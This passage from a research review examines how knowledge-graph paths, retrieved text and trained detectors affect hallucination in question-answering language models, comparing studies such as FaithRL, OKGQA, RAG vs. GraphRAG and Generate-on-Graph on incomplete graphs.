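On CWQ and PUGG, more than 71% of the proposed answers were wrong, so flagging every answer gives an F1 of 83.5, and the detector scored only slightly higher. It did better at ranking answers, with precision averaged over all thresholds of 94% on CWQ and 90% on PUGG, compared with about 72% for a detector that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

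The large lead on WebQSP is harder to interpret. GPT-5-mini missed more than half of the answers labeled wrong there, but "wrong" only means that the answer is not on the dataset's list. Many WebQSP questions have faulty lists, so some of those answers were probably true and supported by the graph. A detector trained on the dataset's labels can learn to flag them anyway.

The flags can also help correct answers. When a program fed the detector's flags back to Llama-4-Scout up to five times, the model's F1 rose by 13 to 14.5 points across the three datasets. Most of the gain came in the first round. The procedure can't recover an answer that is missing from the retrieved graph, and each combination of retriever, answering model and question-answering method needs a newly trained detector.

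Neither detector directly measures whether an answer rests on the supplied paths. For KG-Guard, an answer recalled from memory counts as sound if it is on the dataset's list. Zhu and colleagues' annotators flagged statements that the graph or outside facts contradicted or did not support, so their labels don't separate unsupported answers from false ones. Under their definition, an answer supported by a false triple could also count as a hallucination.

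### Training on graph paths

Another approach is to train the model to reason more reliably. Zhang, Bjerva and Biswas (2025), in *Follow the Path*, used graph paths only to prepare the training data. For about 3,500 CWQ questions, they found the shortest paths in Wikidata between the entities in each question and its expected answer. They gave the questions and paths to two large reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and saved the models' reasoning. After discarding reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, they had about 3,900 examples for fine-tuning smaller models.

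The preparation produced evidence about whether models use paths. Although every path ended at an expected answer, a judge model marked only 65% of the final answers correct, compared with 49% without paths. Missing paths and faulty questions may explain some of the failures, but probably not all.

At test time, the fine-tuned models received only the question, without a graph or paths, so their answers came entirely from knowledge stored in their parameters. The method may help a model recall and combine facts, but readers have no supplied path to check.

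Zhang, Bjerva and Biswas tested the models on six datasets with 23,900 questions. Their headline result is a gain of 6 to 14 points for a model with 32 billion parameters, although they also mention a gain of 16 points on CWQ in the text. These figures use pass@16, which counts a question as solved if any of 16 attempts is right. In a related test on CWQ, the model solved 72% of questions by this measure but only about 45% with one attempt. A model could invent 15 wrong answers to a question and still get full credit, so pass@16 measures whether the model can produce a right answer rather than how often it hallucinates.

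With a single attempt, small models benefited most. On WebQSP, a half-billion-parameter model's score rose by 75% in relative terms. The paper also reports that training with paths helped most on questions needing three or more hops. That finding is shaky, because the researchers estimated hops from the number of Wikidata relations listed for each question and assumed a question with none listed needed more than three.

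In *KG-TRACES*, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to label each step of its reasoning as either taken from the graph or inferred from its own knowledge. For the fight-song question, the model would label the link from "Renegade" to the Steelers as taken from the graph and the team's home state as inferred, so readers would know which step they could not confirm from the graph. The trained model beat RoG's Hits@1 by 1.6 points on WebQSP and 4.8 on CWQ.

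The model generates the labels as text, so they can be wrong. A program could look up every step labeled as coming from the graph, but a match would show only that the step is valid, not that the model relied on it. The training examples were also imperfect. Another language model wrote them after being given the correct answers, and people who checked 150 of them judged that 86% of those from WebQSP and 83% of those from CWQ were sound.

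### Rewarding supported steps

*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to reward reasoning based on the evidence supplied. That evidence was text documents rather than graph paths, but in both cases, rewarding only correct answers gives a lucky guess as much credit as a sound derivation.

FaithRL changes the reward in two ways. The first change makes guessing less attractive. If the untrained model answers a share *x* of the questions correctly and gives wrong answers to a share *y*, the rewards are

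- +*y* for a correct answer, or for declining when the evidence is insufficient
- 0 for declining when the evidence is sufficient
- −*x* for a wrong answer

On MuSiQue, the training dataset, untrained Llama-3.1-8B had *x* = 0.541 and *y* = 0.328. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns 0.328*p* − 0.541(1 − *p*) on average. When a question can be answered from the evidence, declining earns zero, so guessing is better only if *p* is above 62%.

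The other change applies to individual steps. A checking program compares each step with the evidence needed for the question. When an attempt scores better than the model's other attempts at the same question, training reinforces only its supported steps, and when it scores worse, training penalizes only its unsupported ones. For example, if the model correctly identifies Alice's husband but invents his birthplace, training doesn't penalize the first step for the error in the second.

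Gui and colleagues tested this on three sets of multi-hop questions, including some with a necessary document missing, for which the only correct response was to decline. In those cases, an answer recalled from memory counted as a hallucination even if it was true, whereas most scores in this field would count it as correct. The figures below are averages over the three datasets.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: correct | Llama-3.1-8B: hallucinated | Qwen2.5-7B: correct | Qwen2.5-7B: hallucinated |
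|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | 30.4% | 67.8% | 16.2% |
| Reward for right answers only | 80.7% | 16.1% | 82.8% | 14.4% |
| FaithRL | 84.3% | 9.8% | 82.4% | 7.3% |

With Qwen, FaithRL halved the hallucination rate compared with ordinary reinforcement learning and left correctness almost unchanged. Most of that drop seems to come from the new reward for answers, which alone lowered hallucinations from 14.4% to 8.8%. The step-by-step credit alone lowered them only to 12.0%. Each change alone reduced correctness by three to five points, but using both recovered nearly all of that loss.

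During FaithRL training, the share of reasoning steps supported by the evidence rose from 51.4% to 82.5%. That share barely changed when training rewarded only correct answers, so higher accuracy did not make the reasoning better supported.

FaithRL needs training questions with annotated evidence, and the checking program adds about 14% to the computing time. It was not trained on graph paths. For those, a program could verify triples by lookup but would still have to judge whether each one was relevant. The step check shows only that a step cites the right evidence. A model that already knows a fact can cite the matching document but answer from memory, and only a test with altered documents would show which it used.

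## Do graph paths reduce hallucination more than retrieved text?

Text retrieval needs no graph, so most users need to know whether graph paths reduce hallucinations more than a good document search would. The papers that introduced RoG, Think-on-Graph and Graph-constrained Reasoning don't answer this question, because they mainly compare their methods with models that retrieve nothing or with other systems that use a graph. Several newer studies compare graphs with text directly.

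### What a fair comparison needs

The same model should answer from both the graph paths and the retrieved text, since a better model can raise scores more than a better search. Both kinds of evidence should also contain the same facts. If the graph records Bob's birthplace and the documents never mention it, the test measures which source is more complete rather than which form of evidence works better.

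The prompts for graph paths and retrieved text should be about equally long, because a longer prompt is more likely to include the answer. Equal length still doesn't make the comparison neutral. In the first study below, a triple takes up about 16 tokens, so a 2,500-token prompt could hold about 150 triples or ten 250-token passages.

Accuracy alone can't show whether hallucinations became rarer, so the test has to count invented statements, or at least separate wrong answers from refusals.

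### Paths compared with Wikipedia passages

*Can Knowledge Graphs Make Large Language Models More Trustworthy?* (Sui, He and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison for a large public graph. The team, which overlaps with the one behind FiDeLiS, created OKGQA, a set of 850 questions that need paragraph-long answers. A language model wrote the questions from templates, and the researchers used human ratings to revise its instructions. The questions call for descriptions (such as Einstein's contributions to physics), explanations (why Nixon resigned), predictions (where Tesla might innovate next), comparisons or judgments. Because the answers are long, the researchers could use FActScore, which checks each claim against Wikipedia, and SAFE, which checks each claim against Google results.

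The graph evidence came from DBpedia in four steps:

1. A program collected every triple within two hops of the entities in the question, which gave 8,213 triples on average.
2. It cut these to an average of 152 by ranking entities with personalized PageRank. This method estimates how often a random walk that keeps returning to the question's entities would visit each of the others.
3. An embedding tool ranked the remaining entities and relations by similarity to the question. The top *k* received "prizes" from *k* down to 1, and the rest received 0.
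4. The program used the prizes to select separate triples, paths or one connected piece of the graph (a subgraph).

The score of a path is the sum of the prizes along it, minus a penalty for each step. No language model proposes or chooses the path. For a question about the relationship between Aristotle and Alexander the Great, suppose Aristotle has a prize of 2, the relation "influenced" 3 and Alexander 3. If the penalty is 1 per step, the path "Aristotle → influenced → Alexander" scores 2 + 3 + 3 − 1 = 7. Adding a step to Alexander's birthplace, with no prize for the relation or the place, would lower the score to 6.

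Sui and colleagues retrieved the text evidence with IRCoT, a 2022 method that alternates between writing a reasoning step and searching Wikipedia for paragraphs relevant to it. The table shows the percentage of claims each checker found to be supported.

| Evidence in the prompt | GPT-4o, FActScore | GPT-4o, SAFE | GPT-4o-mini, FActScore | GPT-4o-mini, SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3 | 82.5 | 50.2 | 80.1 |
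| Wikipedia passages (IRCoT) | 69.5 | 87.4 | 65.7 | 84.7 |
| Triples | 72.5 | 89.2 | 67.7 | 87.5 |
| Paths | 75.6 | 90.2 | 70.5 | 88.2 |
| Subgraph | 75.3 | 90.8 | 70.1 | 88.7 |

When GPT-4o answered from memory, about 45% of its claims lacked support, as measured by FActScore. Retrieved passages reduced this to 31% and graph paths to 24%, so passages achieved about 70% of the reduction that paths did. Separate triples accounted for half of the paths' six-point lead over passages, and connecting the triples added the other half. Paths and subgraphs did about equally well.

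Graph paths also raised the FActScore of three smaller open models by 19 to 20 points over memory alone, but Sui and colleagues list no results with retrieved text for those models.

### How far the OKGQA result can be trusted

Both kinds of evidence come from Wikipedia, either directly or through DBpedia, which makes the comparison fairer than one between unrelated sources. The paths also don't seem to have scored better by making the answers less complete, which can happen when scores ignore omissions. A judge model rated GPT-4o's answers as more comprehensive with paths than with passages (74.5% against 69.2%).

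However, the questions give the graph an advantage. Sui and colleagues generated them from DBpedia's entities and relations, and found a complete chain of relations in DBpedia for 87% of them. People's real questions would fit the graph less well.

The text method, IRCoT, was also at a disadvantage because it required step-by-step reasoning, which made answers slightly less factual in this study. Without retrieval, step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-4o's FActScore by one point and its SAFE score by 2.4. IRCoT is more comparable to the version in which GPT-4o received paths, reasoned step by step, and took the most consistent of several attempts. That version beat IRCoT by 5.1 points on FActScore but only 1.7 on SAFE.

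Sui and colleagues don't report matching prompt lengths. Modest changes to the evidence can also affect the scores. In a test on 300 questions, adding DBpedia entries in several languages raised GPT-4o-mini's FActScore from 70.1% to 72.8%. That 2.7-point gain is more than half of the lead that graph evidence originally had over retrieved text.

The claim in the paper's summary that the graph methods consistently beat IRCoT, particularly in correctness, is a little too favorable to graphs. The judge's correctness rating for GPT-4o was higher with paths (69.4%) than with passages (66.3%), but lower with triples (65.4%).

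Path retrieval and text retrieval could probably both do better today. IRCoT is an old baseline, and choosing paths by similarity is a weak way to use a graph, since embedding tools did much worse than GCR's trained path model on WebQSP. OKGQA is therefore reasonable evidence that paths can beat a basic text search on questions that suit the graph, but it doesn't show how the best version of each would compare.

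### The advantage of a matching graph

In Sun and colleagues' tests, Think-on-Graph raised scores more when it searched the graph that the dataset's expected answers came from. With ChatGPT as the model, it scored 76.2% on WebQSP when it searched Freebase, the source of those answers, and 68.6% when it searched Wikidata. ChatGPT scored 62.2% when reasoning from memory, so switching to Wikidata cut the benefit from 14 points to about six.

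Part of the drop is probably due to outdated answers in the dataset, such as Ollanta Humala as president of Peru, which match old Freebase data better than current Wikidata. The two graphs also use different names and relations, which can make a correct path harder to find or a correct answer harder to match.

Text retrieval would face the same problem, so a comparison on WebQSP between Freebase paths and current Wikipedia pages would be biased toward the paths, regardless of how well either system worked.

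### Graphs extracted from the same text

Most organizations have documents but no graph of the facts in them. They can use a language model to extract triples from the documents, an approach usually called GraphRAG. The name comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the general term for placing retrieved material in a prompt. With an extracted graph, graph paths and retrieved text can be compared using the same source documents. But the graph can omit facts that the text contains, and it lacks the years of human correction that Wikidata has had.

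Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025), in *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, ran the most careful comparison of this kind. They split each document collection into passages of about 256 tokens and had GPT-4o-mini extract the graphs. The same model, Llama-3.1-8B, wrote all the answers. They tested several ways of using a graph:

- **Triples:** the program finds the entities in the question and collects triples from several hops around them. This is the closest of these methods to the path methods.
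- **Triples and source text:** the prompt also includes the text from which each triple came.
- **Local search:** Microsoft's GraphRAG software supplies entities and relations with written descriptions, plus summaries of small clusters in the graph.
- **Global search:** the same software supplies only broad summaries.
- **HippoRAG2:** a program uses the graph to choose passages, and the model reads the passages themselves.

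Natural Questions (NQ) consists mostly of one-hop questions from Google users, while questions in HotpotQA and MultiHop-RAG need facts from several documents. MultiHop-RAG also includes questions that the documents can't answer, and the last column shows how often the model correctly declined to answer them. All figures are percentages.

| Evidence in the prompt | NQ, F1 | HotpotQA, F1 | MultiHop-RAG, accuracy | Unanswerable, declined |
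|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text passages | 64.8 | 60.0 | 67.0 | 96.0 |
| Triples | 34.3 | 25.0 | 41.2 | 98.7 |
| Triples and source text | 50.3 | 42.6 | 48.5 | 97.3 |
| Local search | 63.0 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 80.1 |
| Global search | 54.5 | 45.2 | 64.4 | 19.3 |
| HippoRAG2 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 70.3 | 85.7 |

Retrieved text was best on one-hop questions. Local search and HippoRAG2 were two to three points better than text on multi-hop questions. Triples alone did very badly, mainly because the extraction missed too much. Only about 66% of the expected answers appeared as entities in the HotpotQA and NQ graphs. The triples that reached the prompt contained the answer for 39% of HotpotQA questions and 32% of NQ questions, compared with 89% and 87% for passages.

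The ranking changes if the aim is to avoid invented answers. On unanswerable questions, the model still gave an answer 1.3% of the time with triples, 4% with passages, 14% with HippoRAG2, 20% with local search and 81% with global search. Broad summaries seem to contain enough related material to lead a model to answer. The low rate for triples may be due more to missing facts than to any benefit of triples, because a model that often receives too little information to answer will also decline often.

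A better graph made the system more accurate overall but also more likely to invent an answer when there was none to find. Han and colleagues repeated the MultiHop-RAG test with a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, writing the answers. When GPT-4o rather than GPT-4o-mini extracted the graph, the accuracy of local search rose from 71.2% to 75.1%, but the share of unanswerable questions that the model answered anyway rose from 11% to 19%. With retrieved passages, that share was 9%.

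### What happens when the prompts are equally long

Local search also had the advantage of more evidence in these tests. On MultiHop-RAG, it put an average of 9,770 tokens of evidence into the prompt, compared with 3,631 for text search. Han and colleagues therefore reran text search with enough extra passages to match that amount. Llama-3.1-70B wrote the answers.

| Evidence in the prompt | All questions | Inference | Comparison | Temporal | Unanswerable, declined |
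|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, 3,631 tokens | 65.8% | 94.9% | 56.3% | 25.7% | 91.4% |
| Text, matched length | 71.0% | 96.0% | 59.6% | 43.7% | 88.7% |
| Local search, 9,770 tokens | 71.2% | 92.0% | 60.2% | 49.1% | 88.7% |

The graph's lead shrank from 5.4 points to 0.2, and the two methods invented answers to unanswerable questions equally often. Overall, most of the graph's apparent benefit came from showing the model more material. Han and colleagues point out that length doesn't explain everything, because local search stayed about five points ahead on questions about the order or timing of events. Text was four points ahead on inference questions, which ask the model to identify something from clues in several documents.

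Length also complicates the results of *When to use Graphs in RAG* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which tested text search and seven graph-based systems on old novels and medical guidelines. For creative tasks, such as retelling a scene as a newspaper article, the paper measured "faithfulness", the share of points in the answer that the retrieved material supports. This is close to the previous section's idea of a supported answer, applied claim by claim.

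| System | Approximate prompt length, novels | Faithfulness, novels | Faithfulness, medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text search with reranking | 900 tokens | 49.2% | 36.7% |
| HippoRAG2 | 1,000 tokens | 49.8% | 58.8% |
| RAPTOR | 3,400 tokens | 70.9% | 60.0% |
| HippoRAG | 7,200 tokens | 71.5% | 69.2% |
| LightRAG | 100,000 tokens | 57.3% | 78.8% |

Xiang and colleagues conclude that graphs make creative answers more reliable. But the systems with the highest scores also had much longer prompts, and 7,000 tokens are more likely than 900 to contain support for a given statement. RAPTOR, which groups passages by topic and summarizes them in layers rather than using a knowledge graph, did almost as well as HippoRAG on the novels.

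HippoRAG2 is a better comparison because its prompts were nearly as short as those of text search. Its faithfulness was 22 points higher than text search's on the medical guidelines, but no higher on the novels. The guidelines link symptoms, drugs and outcomes in a regular way, which may be easier to capture in a graph than a novel's plot. HippoRAG2's medical answers also covered less of the relevant evidence than text search's (52% against 59%), so some of the gain may come from including less in the answers.

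On simple factual questions, Xiang and colleagues found little difference between text search and the best graph system, HippoRAG2. Text search led by 0.8 points on the novels, and HippoRAG2 led by 1.6 points on the medical guidelines. On questions that required connecting several facts, HippoRAG2 led by about 10 points on the novels and 3 on the guidelines.

*Integrated Multimodal AI System for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning, Object Sensing, and Damage Analysis* (2026) reports a similar split for a system that builds a text index and a graph from the same passages. Text search won or tied on about four fifths of questions that a single passage could answer, but the graph won about twice as often across all questions.

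### A large lead from different documents

The largest advantage for graphs appears in *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (Fan, Xue and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether a model that can search repeatedly, refining its query each time, still benefits from a graph. With a single search, the best of five graph-based systems scored 46.7% on HotpotQA, while text search scored 19.0%. The gap was also about 27 points on two other multi-hop datasets. The gap remained large with repeated searches. In the strongest setup, the best graph system scored 58.6% on HotpotQA, while text search scored 38.2%.

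These gaps are misleading because the text and graph systems searched different documents. Text search had to find its passages in a 2018 copy of all of Wikipedia. Fan and colleagues built the graphs from the passages supplied with each question in the datasets, which include the ones needed for the answer. The graph systems therefore started with most of the searching already done. When Han and colleagues gave both kinds of system the same documents, the best graph method led on HotpotQA by only three points.

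Fan and colleagues also picked the best of the five graph systems separately for each dataset, and counted an answer as right if the expected words appeared anywhere in it. Even with these advantages, the graph systems led by an average of only half a point on simpler questions with a single search.

### A test with GPT-5.4

Most of these studies used models from 2024. Wedge, Stutter and colleagues used GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, and recorded refusals separately from wrong answers. They presented their paper, *Reducing Hallucinations in Complex Question Answering using Simple Graph-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), at a workshop of VLDB, a database conference.

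The 510 questions came from MoNaCo, a set of difficult, human-written questions about Wikipedia. One asks for every battle between the Dutch and the English in three wars, and who won each. The model worked as an agent, choosing which search tools to call and when to stop. It was told to answer "unknown" if it couldn't find the information.

The graph held the structure of Wikipedia rather than facts about the world, such as the triple (Bob, father of, Charlie). It linked articles to their sections, sections to paragraphs, and paragraphs to the articles they mention. The agent with graph tools could search the text, look up articles by title, read selected sections and follow links. A second version could only search for paragraphs similar to its query, and a third had no retrieval.

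Wedge and colleagues ran each version three times. The counts below come from the medians in their finer scoring scheme, so the columns don't add up exactly to 510.

| Result | Text search | Text search and graph tools | No retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 59 | 145 | 174 |
| Partly correct | 32 | 59 | 86 |
| Wrong | 49 | 131 | 216 |
| "Unknown" | 362 | 175 | 34 |

Adding graph tools more than doubled the agent's fully correct answers but also raised the number of wrong answers from 49 to 131. The main change was that the agent attempted far more questions. Of those it attempted, it got about 35% wrong with text search and 39% wrong with the graph tools, so its answers did not become more reliable.

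The paper's abstract nevertheless states that graph tools can halve the number of hallucinated answers. In these counts, the graph version had half as many refusals as the version with no retrieval, but only 39% fewer wrong answers. It had well over twice as many wrong answers as text search.

Whether the trade-off was worthwhile depends on how answers are scored. Under a scheme that gives partial credit and subtracts points for wrong answers, the total score rose from 35 with text search to 63 with the graph tools. Under a stricter scheme that counts an incomplete list as wrong, it fell from −31 to −49. Neo4j's *Independent study*, an article from the company whose graph database the researchers used, says GraphRAG makes agents "80% more truthful", which matches the rise from 35 to 63. FalkorDB's *How Graph Architecture Grounds RAG and Prevents Hallucinations*, from a competing vendor, says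 Neo4j funded the work.

The gain in correct answers may not come from the graph structure itself. On a question about how many novels Ernest Hemingway wrote while living abroad, the agent using text search found the right period but missed some of the novels, while the graph tools helped it find them all. An agent that could open whole articles without a graph might have done the same. The agent used only about 10% more tokens in total with the graph tools, so a longer prompt is a less likely explanation for the gain here than in the earlier studies.

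GPT-5.4 gave more fully correct answers without retrieval than with it, but also far more wrong ones. It had probably seen most of the relevant Wikipedia pages in training, and it rarely declined to answer when it had no documents to search. As models memorize more public text, tests based on Wikipedia become a weaker guide to how they will perform on private documents, which they haven't seen in training.

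### Combining graphs and text

Several of these systems combine graphs with text, and the results suggest that a graph often works best as a way to find relevant text. In Han and colleagues' tests, adding the source text to the triples raised F1 by 16 points on NQ and 18 on HotpotQA. HippoRAG2, which uses a graph to find passages but gives the model only the passages, was the best single method on both multi-hop datasets.

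Think-on-Graph 2.0 applies the same idea to a graph that people maintain. It follows relations from entity to entity, as the original does, but also retrieves passages from documents about each entity it reaches. The passages help it decide which entities to keep and can supply details that the graph lacks. In the Canberra example, the search could reach Anthony Albanese through the graph and then find his party in an article about him, instead of relying on the model to remember it. A reader could check that step too, but would have to read a passage rather than look up a triple.

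A simpler way to combine the two is to run both searches and put all the results in one prompt. Han and colleagues tried this because text search and local search often succeeded on different questions. On MultiHop-RAG, the smaller Llama model answered 13.6% of questions correctly only with the graph and 11.6% only with text. With the 70-billion-parameter model, combining the evidence beat the better single method by 6.4%, but the combined prompt was longer than either original and was not included in the length-matched test. On summarization tasks, the combination was usually no better than text alone.

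Another option is to send each question to one method or the other, depending on whether a language model classifies it as a factual lookup or a reasoning problem. This took less computation because it ran only one search per question, but on the same test it improved on the better method by only 1.1%.

A hybrid can also make hallucination worse if nothing checks the result. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026) describes a question-answering system for the staff of a scientific facility. Of the five versions tested, the one with a graph but no corrective loop had the highest hallucination rate, at 11.3%. The full system, which included the loop, gave the best answers. Removing its graph lowered answer quality by 6.4 points, but the uncertainty ranged from a 20.7-point loss to a 5.0-point gain, so the graph's contribution is unclear. The paper recommends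 that organizations improve reranking, the step that reorders search results by relevance, before they add agents.

Extracting a graph also takes much more time and computation than indexing text. For MultiHop-RAG, Han and colleagues needed just over two minutes to prepare the text index and between one and a half and just over two hours to prepare the graphs. On LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, HippoRAG2 used 17.4 million tokens in total, while text search used 4.9 million. HippoRAG2 scored 52.5% overall, compared with 51.1% for text search.

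## What happens when the graph is incomplete, outdated or wrong?

Every knowledge graph is missing some facts and contains some errors, whether volunteers maintain it or a language model extracted it from documents. Path methods can guarantee that each step is in the graph, but that guarantee is less useful when the graph is wrong or lacks facts needed for the answer.

### What one missing triple can do

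A missing triple doesn't make a fact false. If a graph lists no children for Bob, he may have none, or nobody may have entered them. Suppose the question is who Alice's children are, and the graph contains four triples:

- (Alice, married to, Bob)
- (Bob, father of, Charlie)
- (Alice, school, Hill Primary)
- (Hill Primary, head teacher, Erin)

If someone deletes (Bob, father of, Charlie), the outcome depends on the method:

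- **Failure.** A program that looks up "married to, father of" finds nothing. RoG would then have the model answer from memory, and since the model has never read about Alice, it could only guess.
- **Abstention.** A step-by-step search reaches Bob and finds no link to a child. If the prompt allows it, the model can reply that it doesn't know.
- **A wrong entity by a real path.** If a decoding filter permits only complete two-hop paths, the one remaining path goes through the school to Erin. Both of its steps are true, but Erin is not Alice's child.

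The error is harder to notice if the graph also lists Dana as Bob's daughter. All three methods can then find Dana and give half of the right answer, with no sign that anything is missing.

### Why the graph alone can't settle the question

Li and Song (2026) prove in *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* that no filter based only on the graph can avoid both kinds of mistake. Their example is a CWQ question about when the team with the mascot Lou Seal last won the World Series. The graph links Lou Seal to the San Francisco Giants but lacks the triple for the team's latest championship.

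The same incomplete graph could come from a world where the Giants last won in 2014 or from one where they last won in a different year. A rule that uses only the graph must treat the answer "2014" the same way in both worlds. If it rejects the answer, it loses a true one in the first world, and if it accepts the answer, it lets through a false one in the second. A better search can't help, because the graph doesn't contain the information that distinguishes the two worlds.

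The proof is simple, but it applies directly to Graph-constrained Reasoning. Li and Song sort claims into those that the graph supports, those that reliable evidence contradicts, those with no evidence either way, and those that the graph's schema can't express. A filter that permits only valid paths blocks the last three kinds without distinguishing between them.

Their alternative is "soft grounding", which lowers the probability of an unsupported answer without ruling it out:

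new probability ∝ model's probability × e^(−*λ* × cost)

The penalty is low for a chain of reasoning that the graph supports, higher for one it doesn't support and highest for one it contradicts, and *λ* sets the graph's weight. Suppose the graph records the Giants' 2012 title but not their 2014 title, and the model gives "2014" a probability of 0.8 and "2012" a probability of 0.2. A hard filter leaves only "2012". With *λ* = 1, no penalty for "2012" and a penalty of 1 for "2014", the probability of "2014" falls to 0.60, so it is still the more likely answer. With a penalty of 2, it falls to 0.35, and "2012" becomes more likely.

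The result therefore depends on the size of the penalty, which someone has to choose. Li and Song recommend a higher penalty when the graph is likely to be nearly complete. When the best answer is unsupported, they suggest that the system search again, seek verification or abstain. They did not test any of this in experiments. They also accept that a hard filter is reasonable where the graph is known to be complete for the relation in question, as a company's own staff list might be.

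Questions that require many hops are the most vulnerable to gaps in the graph. If each required triple has a 90% chance of being in the graph, a three-hop path is complete only 73% of the time. That calculation assumes that gaps occur independently, but Li and Song point out that they tend to cluster. An obscure person, for example, may be missing from the graph altogether.

### How much accuracy is lost

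In *Generate-on-Graph*, Xu, He and colleagues (2024) measured the loss by deleting triples needed to answer 1,000 questions from each of WebQSP and CWQ. At the 40% level, each triple on the correct path had a 40% chance of being deleted, together with any other triples that directly linked the same two entities. The rest of Freebase stayed intact. The scores are Hits@1.

| Method | CWQ, complete | CWQ, 40% deleted | WebQSP, complete | WebQSP, 40% deleted |
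|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatKBQA, which writes database queries | 76.5% | 39.3% | 78.1% | 49.5% |
| RoG | 66.1% | 54.2% | 88.6% | 78.2% |
| ToG with GPT-3.5 | 47.2% | 37.9% | 76.9% | 63.4% |
| ToG with GPT-4 | 71.0% | 56.1% | 80.3% | 71.8% |

The query-writing system lost the most accuracy, because even a correct query returns nothing when a triple it needs is missing. RoG and ToG can still answer from the model's memory. A two-hop path that needs one triple per hop would remain intact 36% of the time after this deletion, yet ToG with GPT-3.5 kept 80% of its original accuracy on CWQ. Many of its right answers must have come from memory or from another route through the graph.

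GPT-3.5 scored 38.8% on CWQ and 62.2% on WebQSP when it reasoned from memory alone. With 40% of the necessary triples deleted, ToG's search therefore gave it almost no benefit. (ToG's score of 47.2% with the complete graph is lower than the one Sun and colleagues reported, partly because Xu and colleagues did not accept alternative names for the answers.)

Some missing triples matter much more than others. In *MissDiag*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave 13 systems a small graph for each of 1,050 questions and removed up to 30% of its triples in different ways. Removing the triples closest to the answer was the most harmful method for every system, lowering F1 by 10 to 21 points, compared with 2 to 12 points for removing random triples.

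Removing triples around the topic entity that did not include the answer lowered scores by at most 4 points and raised them for several older trained systems, which suggests that those triples had been a distraction. The comparison isn't entirely even, because fewer than 30% of a graph's triples may have qualified for this kind of removal.

Wang and colleagues gave the graphs to four ordinary language models as text. When triples near the answer were missing, scores fell 30 points on questions with several answers and 14 on questions with one. The drop was only about 7 points when the original graph was large, probably because a large graph offered other routes to the answer.

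### Filling gaps from the model's memory

Xu and colleagues' own method, Generate-on-Graph (GoG), lets the model write the missing triples. It needs no training and repeats three kinds of step:

1. **Think.** The model breaks up the question and decides what it needs to know next.
2. **Search.** A program lists the relations around an entity, the model picks the most relevant ones, and the program fetches their triples.
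3. **Generate.** If the search hasn't found the fact, the model writes new triples several times, using its memory and the most relevant triples found so far. It then picks the ones it considers most likely to be right.

For a question about the time zone of Apple's headquarters, the search finds that Apple is based in Cupertino and that Cupertino is in California. The graph has no time zone for Cupertino, so the model writes (Cupertino, timezone, Pacific Standard Time).

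GoG can answer questions that ToG can't. One WebQSP question asks where the Appalachian Mountains run, and Xu and colleagues had deleted the triple placing them in North America. ToG found no path and asked for more information. GoG found several mountains in the range, generated new triples and gave the expected answer, "North America". But the generated triples gave both Alabama and North America as the range's "start location", so the written reasoning was poor even though the answer counted as correct.

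In another case, GoG found no mascot for Syracuse University's sports teams and generated "Orangemen", which is a name for the team. The mascot is Otto the Orange. Once such a triple is in the prompt, it looks like one from the graph. A system that fills gaps this way should at least label the triples the model wrote, as KG-TRACES tries to do.

The table shows Hits@1 with GPT-3.5 as Xu and colleagues deleted more of the necessary triples.

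| Triples deleted | ToG, CWQ | GoG, CWQ | ToG, WebQSP | GoG, WebQSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% | 55.7% | 76.9% | 78.7% |
| 20% | 40.5% | 44.9% | 70.3% | 70.8% |
| 40% | 37.9% | 44.3% | 61.4% | 66.6% |
| 60% | 33.7% | 36.2% | 60.6% | 62.6% |
| 80% | 31.4% | 34.4% | 55.9% | 56.5% |

(The paper gives two scores for ToG on WebQSP at 40%, 61.4% here and 63.4% in its main results.)

GoG beat ToG at every level, probably mostly because it plans better and searches more widely. Generating triples doesn't seem to be the main reason. If it were, GoG's lead should grow as the graph loses triples, but on CWQ it shrank from 8.5 points with the complete graph to 3 points at 80%. In a separate test with the model Qwen-1.5, turning off the generation step lowered GoG's CWQ score by only two points at the 40% level. With 60% of the triples deleted, GoG did worse on CWQ than GPT-3.5 did without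 the graph.

These tests probably overstate how well methods that rely on the model's memory work, because every deleted triple is an old public fact that the model may have seen many times in training. A company's missing records would be much harder to fill in.

### Leaving a gap unfilled

In *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified*, Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026) checked the triples GoG generated against the graph as it was before the deletions. They also built an alternative, TGComplete, which looks for missing facts in Wikipedia. It adds a triple only if the passages seem to support it and otherwise leaves the gap. Both systems used the small model Qwen2.5-7B on 300 questions from each dataset, with 40% of the necessary triples deleted.

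| | GoG, CWQ | TGComplete, CWQ | GoG, WebQSP | TGComplete, WebQSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples added | 507 | 158 | 370 | 257 |
| Exact matches with a deleted triple | 2.6% | 15.2% | 13.5% | 21.4% |
| Questions answered correctly | 39.3% | 38.3% | 64.0% | 68.3% |

Very few of the triples GoG added matched a deleted one. The match had to be exact, so the share that are true is probably higher. TGComplete added far fewer triples and a larger share of them matched, but the two systems' accuracy did not differ significantly. With only 300 questions per test, either system could still be several points more accurate than the other.

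Leaving gaps in the graph unfilled made little difference because the added triples rarely affected the answer. Kang and colleagues found that 95–97% of GoG's right answers did not depend on an added triple that lacked support in the text. Most of these answers could be reached through real triples. For about 30% of GoG's right answers on CWQ, no chain of real or generated triples led to the answer, so the model must have supplied it directly.

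TGComplete can therefore abstain from adding a triple while the model still answers the question from memory, and a user would see little difference. Two people tried to verify a sample of 120 answers and succeeded for only 6.7% of TGComplete's and 5.0% of GoG's.

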